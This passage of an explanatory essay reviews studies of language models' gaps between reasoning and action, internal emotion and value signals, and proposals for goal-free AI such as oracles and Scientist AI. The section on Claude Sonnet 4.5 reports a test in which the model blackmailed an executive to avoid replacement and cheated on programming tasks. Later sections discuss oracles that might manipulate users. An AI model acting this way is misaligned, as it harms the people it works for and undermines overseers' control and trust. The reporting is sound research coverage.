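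They define a greedy choice as the button with the highest score among those the model has already tried. This can differ from the best choice only if the best choice is a button the model has never pressed. So a typical failure is a real but rather specific gap between reasoning and action, in which the model worked out that it should try a new button and then went back to a familiar one that had scored well.

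The models' exploration was also limited when the researchers did not ask for the algorithm. With ten buttons, the two larger versions of Gemma 2 tried about 65% of them in 50 presses, then mostly stopped trying new ones. The smallest version tried 40%. When the models could not reason in writing first, each tried only about 25%.

The smallest version also tended to press a button again if it appeared many times in its history, even if the reward was low. With enough repetitions, it did this 96% of the time, compared with 14% for the largest version. Schmied and colleagues think this is a habit of continuing patterns, left over from pre-training. The same habit may explain some of the excluded games in Zhang's study, in which a model that repeated a useless pattern may have been continuing a text rather than trying to win.

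Several remedies worked, at least in part:

- Reinforcement learning on the rewards from the buttons improved the scores of the two smaller versions. The smallest also tried 12 percentage points more of the buttons.
- An extra reward during training for pressing a new button raised the share of buttons tried from about 50% to 70%.
- Copying worked best of all. A model trained on 32,000 games played by the UCB algorithm did about as well as the algorithm.
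- The largest version needed no training if a rule made it press every button once at the start. It then played almost as well as UCB.

The last result is informative because the model itself was unchanged. Once Gemma 2 had some experience of every button, it could compare them and mostly choose well, so its difficulty was in trying the buttons it didn't yet know. However, Schmied and colleagues trained only the two smaller versions of the model, though they had measured the gap between reasoning and action in the 27-billion-parameter version. They showed that training improves choices and exploration, but did not directly show that it closes that gap.

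### Naming a problem and ordering the wrong amount

Elliot failed at running a business, which is very different from pressing buttons. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) tested models on a task closer to running a business. A model manages the stock of an electronics importer for 26 simulated weeks. Six things can go wrong that the model can't observe directly, such as a blocked port, a failing supplier or a change in demand, and it has to infer them from noisy weekly reports. Each week it places an order and must write down why.

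The costs make timing important. Shipping a unit by sea costs \$4 and usually takes three weeks, while flying it in costs \$15 and takes one week. The importer also pays \$20 for each unit it is short of customer demand, and \$1 a week for each unit in stock or on its way.

Deb and Krishnan score a model by comparing its total cost with the costs of two computer programs. One is a simple rule that tops up the stock to a fixed level every week and ignores all the warning signs. The other sees the same reports as the model, calculates the probability of each hidden problem, and picks the cheapest of several orders across about 200 simulated futures. The score is

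$$\text{skill} = \frac{C_{\text{rule}} - C_{\text{model}}}{C_{\text{rule}} - C_{\text{calculator}}}$$

where each $C$ is a total cost. A model that does no better than the simple rule scores 0, and one that matches the calculating program scores 1. In one game the simple rule cost \$9,101, the calculating program cost \$6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 cost \$8,539, so Claude scored 562/2,169, or 0.26.

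Four models each played the same 50 games:

| Model | Hidden problems named | Average delay in weeks | Skill | Games cheaper than the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 | 0.62 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.49 | 40 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 | −0.13 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 | −0.23 | 28 |

The models noticed problems about equally well but differed greatly in how well they dealt with them. The two that noticed problems fastest would have saved money overall by ignoring every report and following the simple rule.

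Some of the failures look like paralysis. In one game, a port was congested from week 17 to week 24 while demand rose. Claude Sonnet 5 recognised the congestion by week 16 and cut back its sea orders. By week 22 its shelves had been empty for two weeks, but it ordered nothing, on the grounds that 104 units were already on their way. Those units were stuck in the congestion it had recognised. The calculating program kept placing modest orders, which arrived once the port cleared.

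Other failures look like panic. When a canal closed for two weeks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro diagnosed the closure correctly. It then locked in freight rates for four weeks, flew units in, and ordered another 80 by sea, although it was selling about 20 a week and had 117 in transit. It scored −1.45 in that game. Claude also overreacted at times. In each of the nine games where it did worse than the simple rule, it spent more on air freight than the entire cost difference between the two.

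Deb and Krishnan treat all of this as a knowing-doing gap, but they use "knowing" in a weaker sense than Schmied and colleagues do. When the model names a blocked port, it expresses a belief about what is true. To know what to order, it also has to work out when each shipment will arrive and whether protection is worth its price. In the congestion example, Claude reasoned badly about the stranded units and then did what its reasoning recommended, so its mistake was in practical reasoning rather than in failing to act on a correct conclusion.

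Their separate measure of the gap has a similar weakness. In 24% to 34% of the weeks when a model had correctly named a problem, it ran out of stock anyway. But the models ran out less often in weeks when they had missed a problem, presumably because severe problems are easier to notice and more likely to cause a stockout. A stockout may also result from an order placed several weeks earlier. Deb and Krishnan point out both difficulties and don't rank the models by this measure.

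GPT-5.4's results suggest that a model need not act on every problem it diagnoses. It had the best score, even though in 87% of the games where freight rates shot up, it mentioned the problem but never locked in a rate. Some of this inaction may have been sensible, since locking in a rate that has already risen keeps it high.

The scores have other limits. Each model played each game once. The calculating program was also given the true probabilities of the simulated world, while the models had only a description in words, so a score of 1 was very hard to reach. That disadvantage doesn't explain a score below 0, because the simple rule used less information than any of the models had.

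### Measuring the gap inside one model

A more direct approach is to estimate what a model believes and prefers at the moment it acts. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing. The model had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small maze, with the whole map visible in the prompt.

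The researchers trained probes, which are small programs that read a fact off a network's internal activity, to estimate where the model took itself to be and whether it had the key. They then inferred how much it valued each position by finding the values that best explained its own moves. The belief-action gap is the value lost by taking action $a$ instead of the best action given those beliefs:

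$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_s\left[g(s, a')\right] - \mathbb{E}_s\left[g(s, a)\right]$$

Here $g(s, a)$ is the inferred value of the position that action $a$ leads to from position $s$, and $\mathbb{E}_s$ is the average over the positions the model might represent as its own. Suppose the probe gives a 90% chance that the model represents itself as being in one cell, where moving up is worth 2 and moving right is worth 1, and a 10% chance that it represents itself as being in another, where moving up is worth 0 and moving right is worth 3. On average, moving up is then worth 1.8 and moving right 1.2, so if the model moves right, the gap is 0.6.

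Over 3,194 moves, the average gap was 0.467 when the researchers made the model move immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned. Reasoning therefore brought its moves closer to its apparent beliefs and preferences. The probe results suggest that this was not because the model had a clearer picture of the maze. On positions absent from their training data, the probes identified the model's exact cell 35% of the time before reasoning and 13% afterwards. But the map was still in the prompt, so the model may have stopped storing its position where the probes could detect it.

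The inferred values need even more caution. They predicted the model's moves in new positions only 29% of the time before reasoning and 45% afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions. The researchers also fitted separate values before and after reasoning, so the two gaps are not on exactly the same scale. Inferring values from the model's choices assumes that the model has preferences, so it cannot show that it does. Inferring a person's utility function from their behaviour has the same weakness.

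Other results in the study don't depend on inferred values. In three examples, the model correctly answered that there was a wall in one direction and then walked into it anyway. The researchers also interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and made it choose a move. In 161 cases, its choice changed from a best move to a worse one. In 66 of these, it still answered all six questions about its situation correctly, so a loss of knowledge probably wasn't the cause.

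The model's written reasoning had a much stronger influence. Okcu and colleagues added a sentence stating that the model's second most probable move was correct. The model switched to that move every time if it had given its top move less than a 70% chance, and 62.5% of the time even if it had given it 95% or more. A neutral sentence changed its choice in only about 10% of cases. When they inserted reasoning from a different position in the maze, the model tended to make the move that suited that position, even when the current map required a different one.

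### How the models compare with the patients

Gemma 2's failure only superficially resembles that of the three patients who could explain which IGT decks were bad but kept choosing them. Gemma 2 went back to the best option it had tried so far, which is often reasonable, but it did so too early.

Healthy people show nearly the opposite pattern. Gemma 2 calculated that it should explore but didn't, while Maia and McClelland's players knew which deck looked best and may have explored anyway. A mismatch between stated knowledge and choice can therefore have very different causes, and it can occur in people with normal emotions and brains.

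A small change in the task can also remove much of the problem in both cases. Gemma 2 played almost perfectly after a rule made it try each button once. Patients with vmPFC damage played about as well as healthy people when Fellows and Farah reordered the cards so that the bad decks lost money early. Both changes provided the important evidence sooner, without giving the player any new values.

We should be wary of the comparison with patients because a person's words and hand movements can depend on partly separate circuits, so an injury can leave someone able to explain a game but unable to play it. In a language model, the same network writes the explanation and then the action. Gemma 2's failure therefore has to lie in how the network uses what it has just written. In gpt-oss-20b, the written reasoning very strongly influenced the next move, which doesn't seem to be true of patients who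 explain the right choice and make the wrong one.

### Missing values, a weak link or too little training

At least three explanations could account for the models' failures. The first, suggested by the argument from the patients, is that the models lack valuation. This fits the results poorly if it means that they cannot tell better outcomes from worse ones, because a greedy choice requires a ranking, and the largest Gemma 2 compared the buttons well after trying them all. A narrower version, that the models give some things the wrong weight, fits better. Gemma 2 seems to have put too little value on finding things out, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro put too much on protection from a two-week closure. Those are faults of internal evaluation, but they are not evidence of a "flat" landscape like the one that Damasio attributed to Elliot.

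The second explanation is that the models have the right information, and even the right conclusion, but these don't determine what they do. Schmied's experiment is the best evidence for this, because the model had just calculated which button to press. The walls in the maze are also good examples, though there are only three. Deb and Krishnan describe a study by Cheng and colleagues in which models decided whether to use a tool such as a calculator. The model's assessment that it needed the tool and its eventual action were both readable inside the network, but they diverged in the later layers, closer to the output. The results from *STOCKTAKE* support this explanation less than they seem to, because some of the models acted on wrong conclusions.

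The third explanation is that the models had too little training in making decisions. Most pre-training text describes decisions whose consequences the writer does not have to face. If this is right, practice with feedback and copying an expert should both help, and they did. Schmied and colleagues also trained the smallest Gemma 2 to play noughts and crosses, and its average result against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75, where 1 is a win and 0 a draw. The model also learned to draw with a strong search program that had beaten it almost every time.

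This explanation is about where the fault comes from, so it doesn't really compete with the first two. Training might have corrected the model's evaluations, strengthened the link from conclusion to action, or just taught it a habit of trying new buttons. To find out which, researchers could repeat the UCB test on the same model before and after training. If the model calculated the right button equally often both times but pressed it more often after training, training would have strengthened the link.

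As with DeepSeek's reasoning models, the evaluation came from training, here through rewards from the buttons or the scores of the UCB player that the model copied. This did not require a standing goal, because the trained model still plays only when someone starts a game.

### How well current agents handle long tasks

Despite this gap, newer models can complete long tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, based on how many hours they take skilled humans. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that publicly available models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Elliot could spend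 a whole day on one document. An agent that often got stuck like that, or regularly ignored its own conclusions, could not complete tasks this long half the time.

Similarly, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months the best models went from struggling at the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. Such fast progress suggests that failures like those of Gemma 2, a 2024 model, are not a permanent limit on language models. Newer models differ from older ones in size, training and how long they reason, so the progress doesn't show which change removed the failures.

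Success on long tasks also doesn't show that the newer models manage without internal evaluation. They may succeed because they have become better at judging whether an approach is working. Their success shows only that either these models do some evaluating or planning well doesn't require it.

Models do worse on tasks that have no exact test of success. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

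The research group Epoch AI found much the same when it gave models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models averaged 65% on the group's marking scheme. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) covers a later round that included newer models. None of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. They tended to rely on their first attempts, had trouble picking out the most important findings, and preferred their own output to better work by people.

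Relying on a first attempt is a little like pressing the first button that pays well. A model that prefers its own weaker work has a different fault, because its judgement is wrong rather than correct but ignored. Elliot's judgement seemed sound, at least in the laboratory, where his stated choices were much like anyone else's, but he failed to act on it.

Models may show this pattern because they depend on being given a clear criterion for success, and their own sense of quality is too poor to replace a missing one. But they have also had far more useful practice on tasks with a clear criterion, because reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, and this could explain the pattern too. Results on long tasks cannot separate the two explanations, because the tasks that lack a clear criterion are also the hardest to train on.

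## Emotion and value signals inside language models

A model's success on a long task doesn't show whether it judged its options along the way. Researchers can look for such judgements inside the network, where they can read and change every number. Several teams have found internal states that resemble emotions or estimates of success, though nobody designed the models to have them. It is much harder to find out whether the models need these states.

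### Reading and changing a model's internal state

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A concept often corresponds to a direction in these lists, meaning a fixed pattern of increases and decreases. To find a direction for fear, researchers can run the model on frightening passages and on neutral ones, average the activations for each set, and subtract:

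$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{frightening}} - \bar{h}_{\text{neutral}}$$

Suppose a layer had only two numbers, which averaged (3, 1) on frightening passages and (1, 1) on neutral ones. The fear direction is the difference, (2, 0), so the fear signal is in the first number. If the model's current state is (2, 4), researchers can add half the direction to get (3, 4). This is called steering, and it should make the model act more as it does when reading a frightening text. They can also remove the signal by setting the first number to its neutral average of 1.

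Measuring, increasing and removing a signal inside a model provide different kinds of evidence. If the signal's measured value rises whenever a text is frightening, the signal is present. If increasing that value changes what the model does, the signal can influence behaviour. To show that the model needs the signal, researchers have to remove it without damaging anything else.

### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

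In *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic looked for emotions in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "afraid" and "brooding", and had the model write short stories about characters who felt each one. They ran the stories back through the model and used its activations to calculate a direction for each emotion.

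The directions responded to meaning, not just to emotional words. When a user mentioned taking a painkiller and asked for advice, the "afraid" direction became more active as the stated dose rose towards a dangerous level, while "calm" became less active.

The researchers tested whether the directions were related to preferences by having the model choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, some appealing and some repugnant. Directions for pleasant emotions were more active when the model read about activities it tended to choose. Adding one of these directions while the model read an option also made it more likely to choose that option. This is good evidence of internal evaluation, because the directions' activity tracks how much the model favours an option, and changing that activity changes what the model chooses.

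Steering also changed more serious behaviour. In one test, the model played an email assistant that learned it was about to be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive 22% of the time. Adding the "desperate" direction raised this to 72%, and adding "calm" reduced it to zero. In another test, the model faced programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating. Strengthening the "desperate" direction raised the rate of cheating from about 5% to about 70%, sometimes without any sign of emotion in the model's writing.

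These experiments show that the signals influence which action the model takes. They didn't measure whether it could still work out a good action, so they don't show that it needs the signals to plan. The effect of desperation also fits Sloman's objection that strong emotions often interfere with sensible decisions.

Sofroniew and colleagues say that their results don't show whether the model feels anything. They use the term "functional emotions" for behaviour that resembles that of a person with an emotion and depends on an internal representation of it. The directions mostly track the emotion that matters for the current text, which may belong to a character in a story, so they are unlikely to represent a lasting mood and even less likely to represent a standing goal. Luo Lab's *How Emotions Affect LLMs*, a commentary from Stanford, suggests that people could use such methods for a kind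 of psychiatric monitoring of models. It also says it is debatable whether the results can teach us about biological brains.

The directions seem to come largely from pre-training, though later training changed how active they were. This gives some support to Sutskever's suggestion that a model could pick up valuation from human text.

### Giving a small model an emotional memory

The closest parallel to the somatic marker hypothesis is an experiment in *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge*, by Jared Glover of CapSen Robotics. Glover studied Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model with one billion parameters. He used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activations into thousands of features that are easier to interpret. At a late layer, 310 features were active on emotional passages but not on neutral ones.

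To store a memory, the system recorded the model's activations during an experience and kept the 50 features that differed most from their average over all the experiences. It combined these into a vector $e$, which Glover calls an echo. When a later situation resembled the stored one, the system added the echo to the activations $h$ at every word:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\frac{\lVert \bar{h} \rVert}{\lVert e \rVert}\,e$$

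The fraction scales the echo to the size of a typical activation, so an $\alpha$ of 0.20 adds a signal one-fifth that size.

The model then chose between a blue path, where earlier travellers had suffered injuries and delays, and a red path, where they had arrived safely. It could receive a written summary of these facts, the echo, both or neither. Each condition had 40 trials, half with the bad path listed first. Glover gives the overall results and most of those for trials with the bad path first, from which we can work out the last column:

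| What the model received | Good choices | Bad path listed first | Good path listed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20% | 0% | 40% |
| Echo only | 22% | – | – |
| Facts only | 52% | 10% | 95% |
| Facts and echo | 80% | 70% | 90% |

Glover compares the model that had only the facts to a patient with vmPFC damage, and the model with both the facts and the echo to a healthy person. On this view, the echo helps the model turn knowledge into action.

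The results for the two orders suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the model tends to pick the first option. With only the facts, it chose whichever path came first in 37 of 40 trials, so its score of 52% mostly reflects this tendency. The echo helped only when the tendency led to the bad path. Nothing suggests that the patients who could explain the Iowa Gambling Task (IGT) failed for a similar reason.

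A stronger comparison would add a random signal of the same size to the facts. Any disturbance, related to emotion or not, might weaken the habit and let the facts determine the outcome. The echo had almost no effect without the facts, but this doesn't rule out a general disturbance, because the model then had no facts to use in place of the habit.

The size of the benefit is also uncertain. The observed rates were 52% and 80%, but with 40 trials per condition, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 47 percentage points. All the trials used one small model and one simple choice. Glover tested a range of strengths, found that weak echoes had no effect on decisions, and chose 0.20, where good choices rose sharply. At that strength, about half the responses turned into unrelated stories, and the 40 trials include only valid responses.

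He calls the task a simplified version of the IGT, but it leaves out most of what makes that game hard. The model received a summary identifying the bad path and made a single choice. It didn't have to draw cards, learn from gains and losses, or give up a first impression.

In another experiment, the model continued stories set in places more or less similar to a warehouse district where a character had been robbed. A Google model, which wasn't shown which memory, if any, the first model had received, rated how threatening each continuation was. With no memory, the rating rose by 0.56 points for each step up in similarity. It rose by 0.80 with the echo, 1.20 with the facts and 1.13 with both. The echo alone changed the tone of the stories, but the written facts changed it more, and adding the echo to the facts did not strengthen the effect.

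### Anger and happiness at the card table

*Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, by Ho and colleagues, used the full 100-card game but a less direct way to induce emotion. Each model wrote a short scene that would make someone happy, sad, angry or anxious, without naming the emotion. This scene stayed in the conversation during the game, as if the model had said it about itself. The main experiments used four models with up to 20 billion parameters, in three kinds of agent that differed in how they kept track of earlier rounds.

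On average, the induced emotions did not significantly affect how well the models played. Emotions seem to affect people's play more. In a 2008 study by De Vries and colleagues, happy people improved quickly early in the game, while sad people improved more gradually.

Anger did make OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b less likely to recover in rounds 21 to 40 when it had chosen mostly bad decks in the first 20. Ho and colleagues interpret this as reduced sensitivity to penalties. The other models did not show this pattern clearly.

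In the simplest kind of agent, anger also made Qwen2.5-7B settle on a deck about 11 rounds earlier, an effect too strong to attribute to chance. But anger made gpt-oss-20b settle later in the same kind of agent. Neither change reliably led to worse choices.

These results are compatible with Glover's because the two studies tested different things. A somatic marker is a response to a particular option, such as unease about deck B. Ho's scenes were unrelated to the decks, so any emotion they produced was more like a bad mood brought to the game. The models may also have stopped representing the emotion after a few rounds, especially if emotion signals in these models are as short-lived as those in Sonnet 4.5. Ho and colleagues checked whether the scenes induced emotions by asking the models to rate their own, but a model that has just written an angry scene can give a plausible rating whatever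 its internal state.

Together, the two studies show that an emotion signal can sometimes influence a choice, but they give little reason to think that models need one. The models in Ho's study learned to favour the good decks even in the neutral condition, which had no mood-inducing scene.

### Consistent preferences between 500 outcomes

A model might evaluate outcomes without anything that resembles emotion. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The models had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers asked each question in both orders, so a model that always answered "A" would appear indifferent between the two outcomes.

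They then tried to explain each model's answers by giving every outcome $x$ an average utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$, which measures how much that utility varies. To predict a choice between $x$ and $y$, they divided the gap between the two averages by the combined spread:

$$z = \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}$$

The normal curve then converts $z$ to the chance of choosing $x$. If two outcomes have average utilities of 2 and 1 and variances of 0.5 each, $z$ is 1, so the model should choose the first about 84% of the time.

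These utilities fitted the answers of larger models better than those of smaller ones. The chance that preferences among three outcomes were cyclic (A over B, B over C, and C over A) fell below 1% in the largest models, compared with 25% for random choices. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that large models have value systems "in a meaningful sense" and report finding internal representations of the utilities.

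Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell criticised this kind of evidence in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025). They found that models' stated preferences changed a great deal with the format of the question. They also re-examined the claim in *Utility Engineering* that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than lives in others. When they let the model give a neutral answer, it usually did.

The criticism weakens claims about what models care about more than it weakens the finding that their choices are consistent. A forced choice can make a tiny leaning look like a preference, but if the model had no leanings, its choices would be circular far more often (A over B, B over C, and C over A). Khan and colleagues' results suggest that some of these leanings are too weak or too dependent on wording to count as values.

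A model could also give consistent answers, and so seem to have stable preferences, by always predicting what a typical person would say. To rank the outcomes, it would still need to estimate how good they are from that person's point of view, so the result is evidence of internal evaluation. It is much weaker evidence of standing goals, since the models only answered questions and did not act to bring about the outcomes they preferred.

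### Removing the neurons that predict success

The internal evaluation most relevant to competent planning is probably an estimate of whether the current approach will work. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, found related signals in Llama 3 70B while it learned simple tasks from rewards listed in its prompt. The signals resembled temporal difference errors, which measure how much an estimate of future reward has just risen or fallen. The noughts and crosses program uses the same quantity, $V(s') - V(s)$, to correct its table. Llama had learned to predict text and had not been trained on these tasks.

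Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, went further and removed such a signal. They worked mainly with Qwen models trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics. They trained a probe to predict from a model's activations whether the model would solve a problem, then found the 1% of neurons in a layer that mattered most to the probe. (A "neuron" here is one number in the list of activations.) They call these "value neurons" because the neurons predict the value function of a task that gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

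The researchers then set these neurons to zero in a model with seven billion parameters. The table shows its percentage of correct answers before and after they did this in the second layer:

| Test | What it requires | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Competition mathematics | 75.2 | 37.0 |
| GSM8K | School arithmetic problems | 93.0 | 52.8 |
| ARC | Science questions | 82.2 | 66.2 |
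| PopQA | Recalling facts | 42.6 | 46.2 |
| EntityQuestions | Recalling facts | 27.2 | 24.2 |

Doing the same in the fifth layer reduced the MATH500 score to 1.2%. Zeroing the same number of random neurons lowered it by less than one point on average. The damage affected reasoning far more than memory for facts. On its face, this is the best evidence so far that a language model needs an internal evaluation to reason.

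There are several reasons to doubt that interpretation. Before the model starts its answer, the neurons predict only moderately well whether it will succeed. Given one problem the model will solve and one it won't, they rank the first higher about 67% of the time, averaged over four models and two tests. Ranking by question length alone is right 62% of the time, and for the smallest model it is more accurate than using the neurons. So the neurons may partly represent how long or complicated a problem looks, which a model could need for reasons other than judging its chances. Another reason for doubt is that Xu and colleagues removed the neurons only in layers 2 to 5, before the model had done most of its processing.

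Removing the neurons may have done unrelated damage. Some neurons normally have very large activations, and setting them to zero puts the network in a state it never encounters. Xu and colleagues tested for this by zeroing other neurons that had unusually large activations or were important. This usually did little harm, but zeroing third-layer neurons chosen by one measure of importance cut the MATH500 score by 27 points. The researchers accept that large activations remain a possible explanation. They also say that probes trained on different solutions might pick out different neurons, and they describe their evidence as preliminary.

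The contrast with factual recall is also weaker than it looks, because general damage could look like a specific loss of reasoning. A fact takes a few words to state, but a mathematical solution can take hundreds, and one mistake can ruin it. If the damage spoiled one step in a hundred, the model would still get 99% of one-step answers right, but would finish only about 37% of hundred-step solutions without a mistake.

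Xu and colleagues identified a second group of neurons that respond when a solution starts going better or worse. They had each model write four versions of each next paragraph, and an outside program used these neurons to pick one. On average, the three models solved 72.3% of the MATH500 problems this way, compared with 66.1% when the paragraphs were picked at random. The signal therefore contains useful information about which path to take. But because the program made the choice, the result doesn't show that the models use this information themselves. The patients who could say which decks were bad but didn't avoid them may similarly have had information that they didn't use in choosing.

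Some of the value neurons were present before reinforcement learning. When Xu and colleagues looked for value neurons in the Qwen model before this training, about 44% of those they found were the same as in the trained model, compared with about 1% expected from random selection. Like the Anthropic study, this result suggests that pre-training already produces some evaluation.

### What a test of necessity would need

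A convincing test would have to show that removing the signal leaves the model's knowledge and its ability to carry out single steps intact but impairs its ability to choose well among them, which is the pattern Damasio thought he saw in Elliot. A final score in mathematics can't show this, so researchers would have to test the model separately on facts, on individual calculations and on choosing between two half-finished solutions.

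A language model can lose one ability while largely keeping others. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in experiments on six models, removing neurons important for language reduced accuracy by 20.4% on other language tasks but by less than 0.5% on tasks in other domains. The models then made grammatical mistakes but mostly reasoned as before. When neurons important for physical reasoning were removed instead, the models wrote fluent sentences but reached wrong conclusions. These results form a double dissociation, which nobody has yet shown between valuation and knowledge in a language model.

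The test would also need a gentler way of removing the signal. Researchers could set a neuron to its average value, or to its value on a different problem of the same length and difficulty, instead of setting it to zero. The network would then stay close to its normal state but lose the information about how this attempt is going. If the signal guides the model's choices, putting the original value back should restore those choices, and inserting a high value during a bad approach should make the model persist with it.

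A negative result would be hard to interpret, because the model might keep copies of the same estimate in other layers or recalculate it from the text it has written. Okcu and colleagues found that editing activations had only a weak effect on gpt-oss-20b's moves in the maze, while adding a sentence to its reasoning often changed them. Removing neurons won't erase an evaluation the model has already written, such as "this approach isn't working", so researchers would have to remove the written judgements as well.

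The results of even a perfect experiment of this kind would apply only to the model tested. That model may have come to rely on value signals because they were available, and another might learn to plan without them. To test whether planning requires value signals in general, researchers could penalise a model throughout training whenever a probe could read a value estimate from its activations, and see whether it still learned to plan. If it did, they would have to check that it had not learned to store the estimate in a form the probe couldn't read.

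## Can a highly capable AI remain goal-free?

Suppose researchers ran that experiment and no model learned to plan while they suppressed its value signals. They would have good evidence that planners need internal evaluation, but they would still not know whether a capable AI must have goals. People use "goal-free" for at least four different claims, and only one of them rules out internal evaluation:

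- A capable AI can do without internal evaluation, so it never estimates how good a situation or an option is.
- A capable AI can evaluate by supplied criteria only, using whatever standard of success comes with the task.
- A capable AI can have no standing goals, so no preference of its own carries over from task to task and starts action without a request.
- A capable AI can be prediction-only. It estimates what is true or what will happen, and never acts.

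A weather forecasting program fits all four claims. A chess program scores positions and picks moves, so it fits only the claims about supplied criteria and standing goals. Some less obvious cases also fit some claims but not others. An assistant that picks a quiet restaurant when nobody mentioned noise has gone beyond its supplied criterion, but its preference for quiet is a standing goal only if it can lead the assistant to do something unasked. And a system that only makes predictions might still prefer some outcomes and skew its predictions to bring them about.

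### Tools, oracles, services and simulators

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that advanced AI could work like Google Maps. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern quotes his account at length in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Google Maps scores possible routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A user who dislikes it can change the settings. Karnofsky thought tools and agents share a first step, calculating which action would maximise some parameter. A tool then summarises the calculation for a person, while an agent carries out the action. Since the tool still scores every option, his claim is that a capable AI can evaluate options using only the criteria it is given.

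That second step is easy to replace. Connecting a tool's output to software that carries it out creates an agent, which is roughly how people build language model agents.

The tool's summary can also cause trouble. *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”?*, from the discussion of Karnofsky's post, describes a program that searches for the most effective report to give a sick patient. It finds one so frightening that the patient's reaction would be fatal, which would eliminate the disease. A program that chose reports only for their accuracy would not favor one for that effect.

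Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom studied oracle AI in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012). An oracle acts only by answering questions, so it comes closest to the prediction-only claim, but they did not assume that it would lack goals. They examined ways of controlling an oracle whose motives might be bad, and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but still potentially dangerous. Gwern takes several problems from Bostrom's later book, including that an oracle could steer its users toward easy questions or change the world to make it easier to predict.

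In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed that general ability could come from many separate AI services, including services that develop new ones. Each does a bounded job and stops. A service may evaluate options and even act during its job, but Drexler claims that no part of the system needs standing goals. According to Gwern, he expected narrow tools to win out economically, but he didn't dismiss the danger from agents. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as writing that the importance of such concerns "is assumed, not debated".

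*Simulators* (2022), a forum post by the pseudonymous writer janus, argues that a language model trained only to predict text can write as characters who have goals without having goals itself. Such a model can continue a speech by a ruthless general or a letter by a timid clerk, but on this view the network has no aims of its own, much as the laws of physics have none. Even so, a character with dangerous aims could do harm if its words control a computer. Companies now also train their models to play one assistant in nearly every conversation, so that character's preferences can return each time someone runs the model. The distinction between the character's goals and the network's then matters much less in practice.

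Scientist AI, a newer design from the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues, is the most developed of these proposals.

| Proposal | Version of the claim | What it still contains |
|---|---|---|
| Tool AI | Supplied criteria only | A score for every option |
| Oracle AI | Nearest to prediction-only | Possibly goals of its own |
| AI services | No standing goals | Evaluation and action within each job |
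| Simulators | Prediction-only, for the network | Characters with aims |
| Scientist AI | Prediction-only, for its central part | Explicit criteria in the surrounding code |

None of these five proposals depends on the claim that a capable AI can do without internal evaluation. The six-step argument is directed most clearly against that claim, so it could refute the claim without refuting any of the proposals.

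### How Scientist AI should work

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and his colleagues first proposed a non-agentic AI that could help scientists and act as a check on AI agents. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents a fuller design with three stages.

The first stage rewrites the training data. Suppose a company claims on its website that its pills cure colds. A language model trained on that page learns to write such sentences. Scientist AI would instead record that the company made the claim, with the date and source, and that record is true whether or not the pills work. Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of running code enter the data as plain facts. The statement "the pills cure colds" becomes a hidden variable, which means the system has to infer whether it is true.

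The second stage trains the Predictor, which receives a statement and gives the probability that it is true. The target is the answer that Bayes' rule would give from the data. For the pills, that works out as

$$P(\text{work} \mid \text{claim}) = \frac{P(\text{claim} \mid \text{work})\,P(\text{work})}{P(\text{claim})}$$

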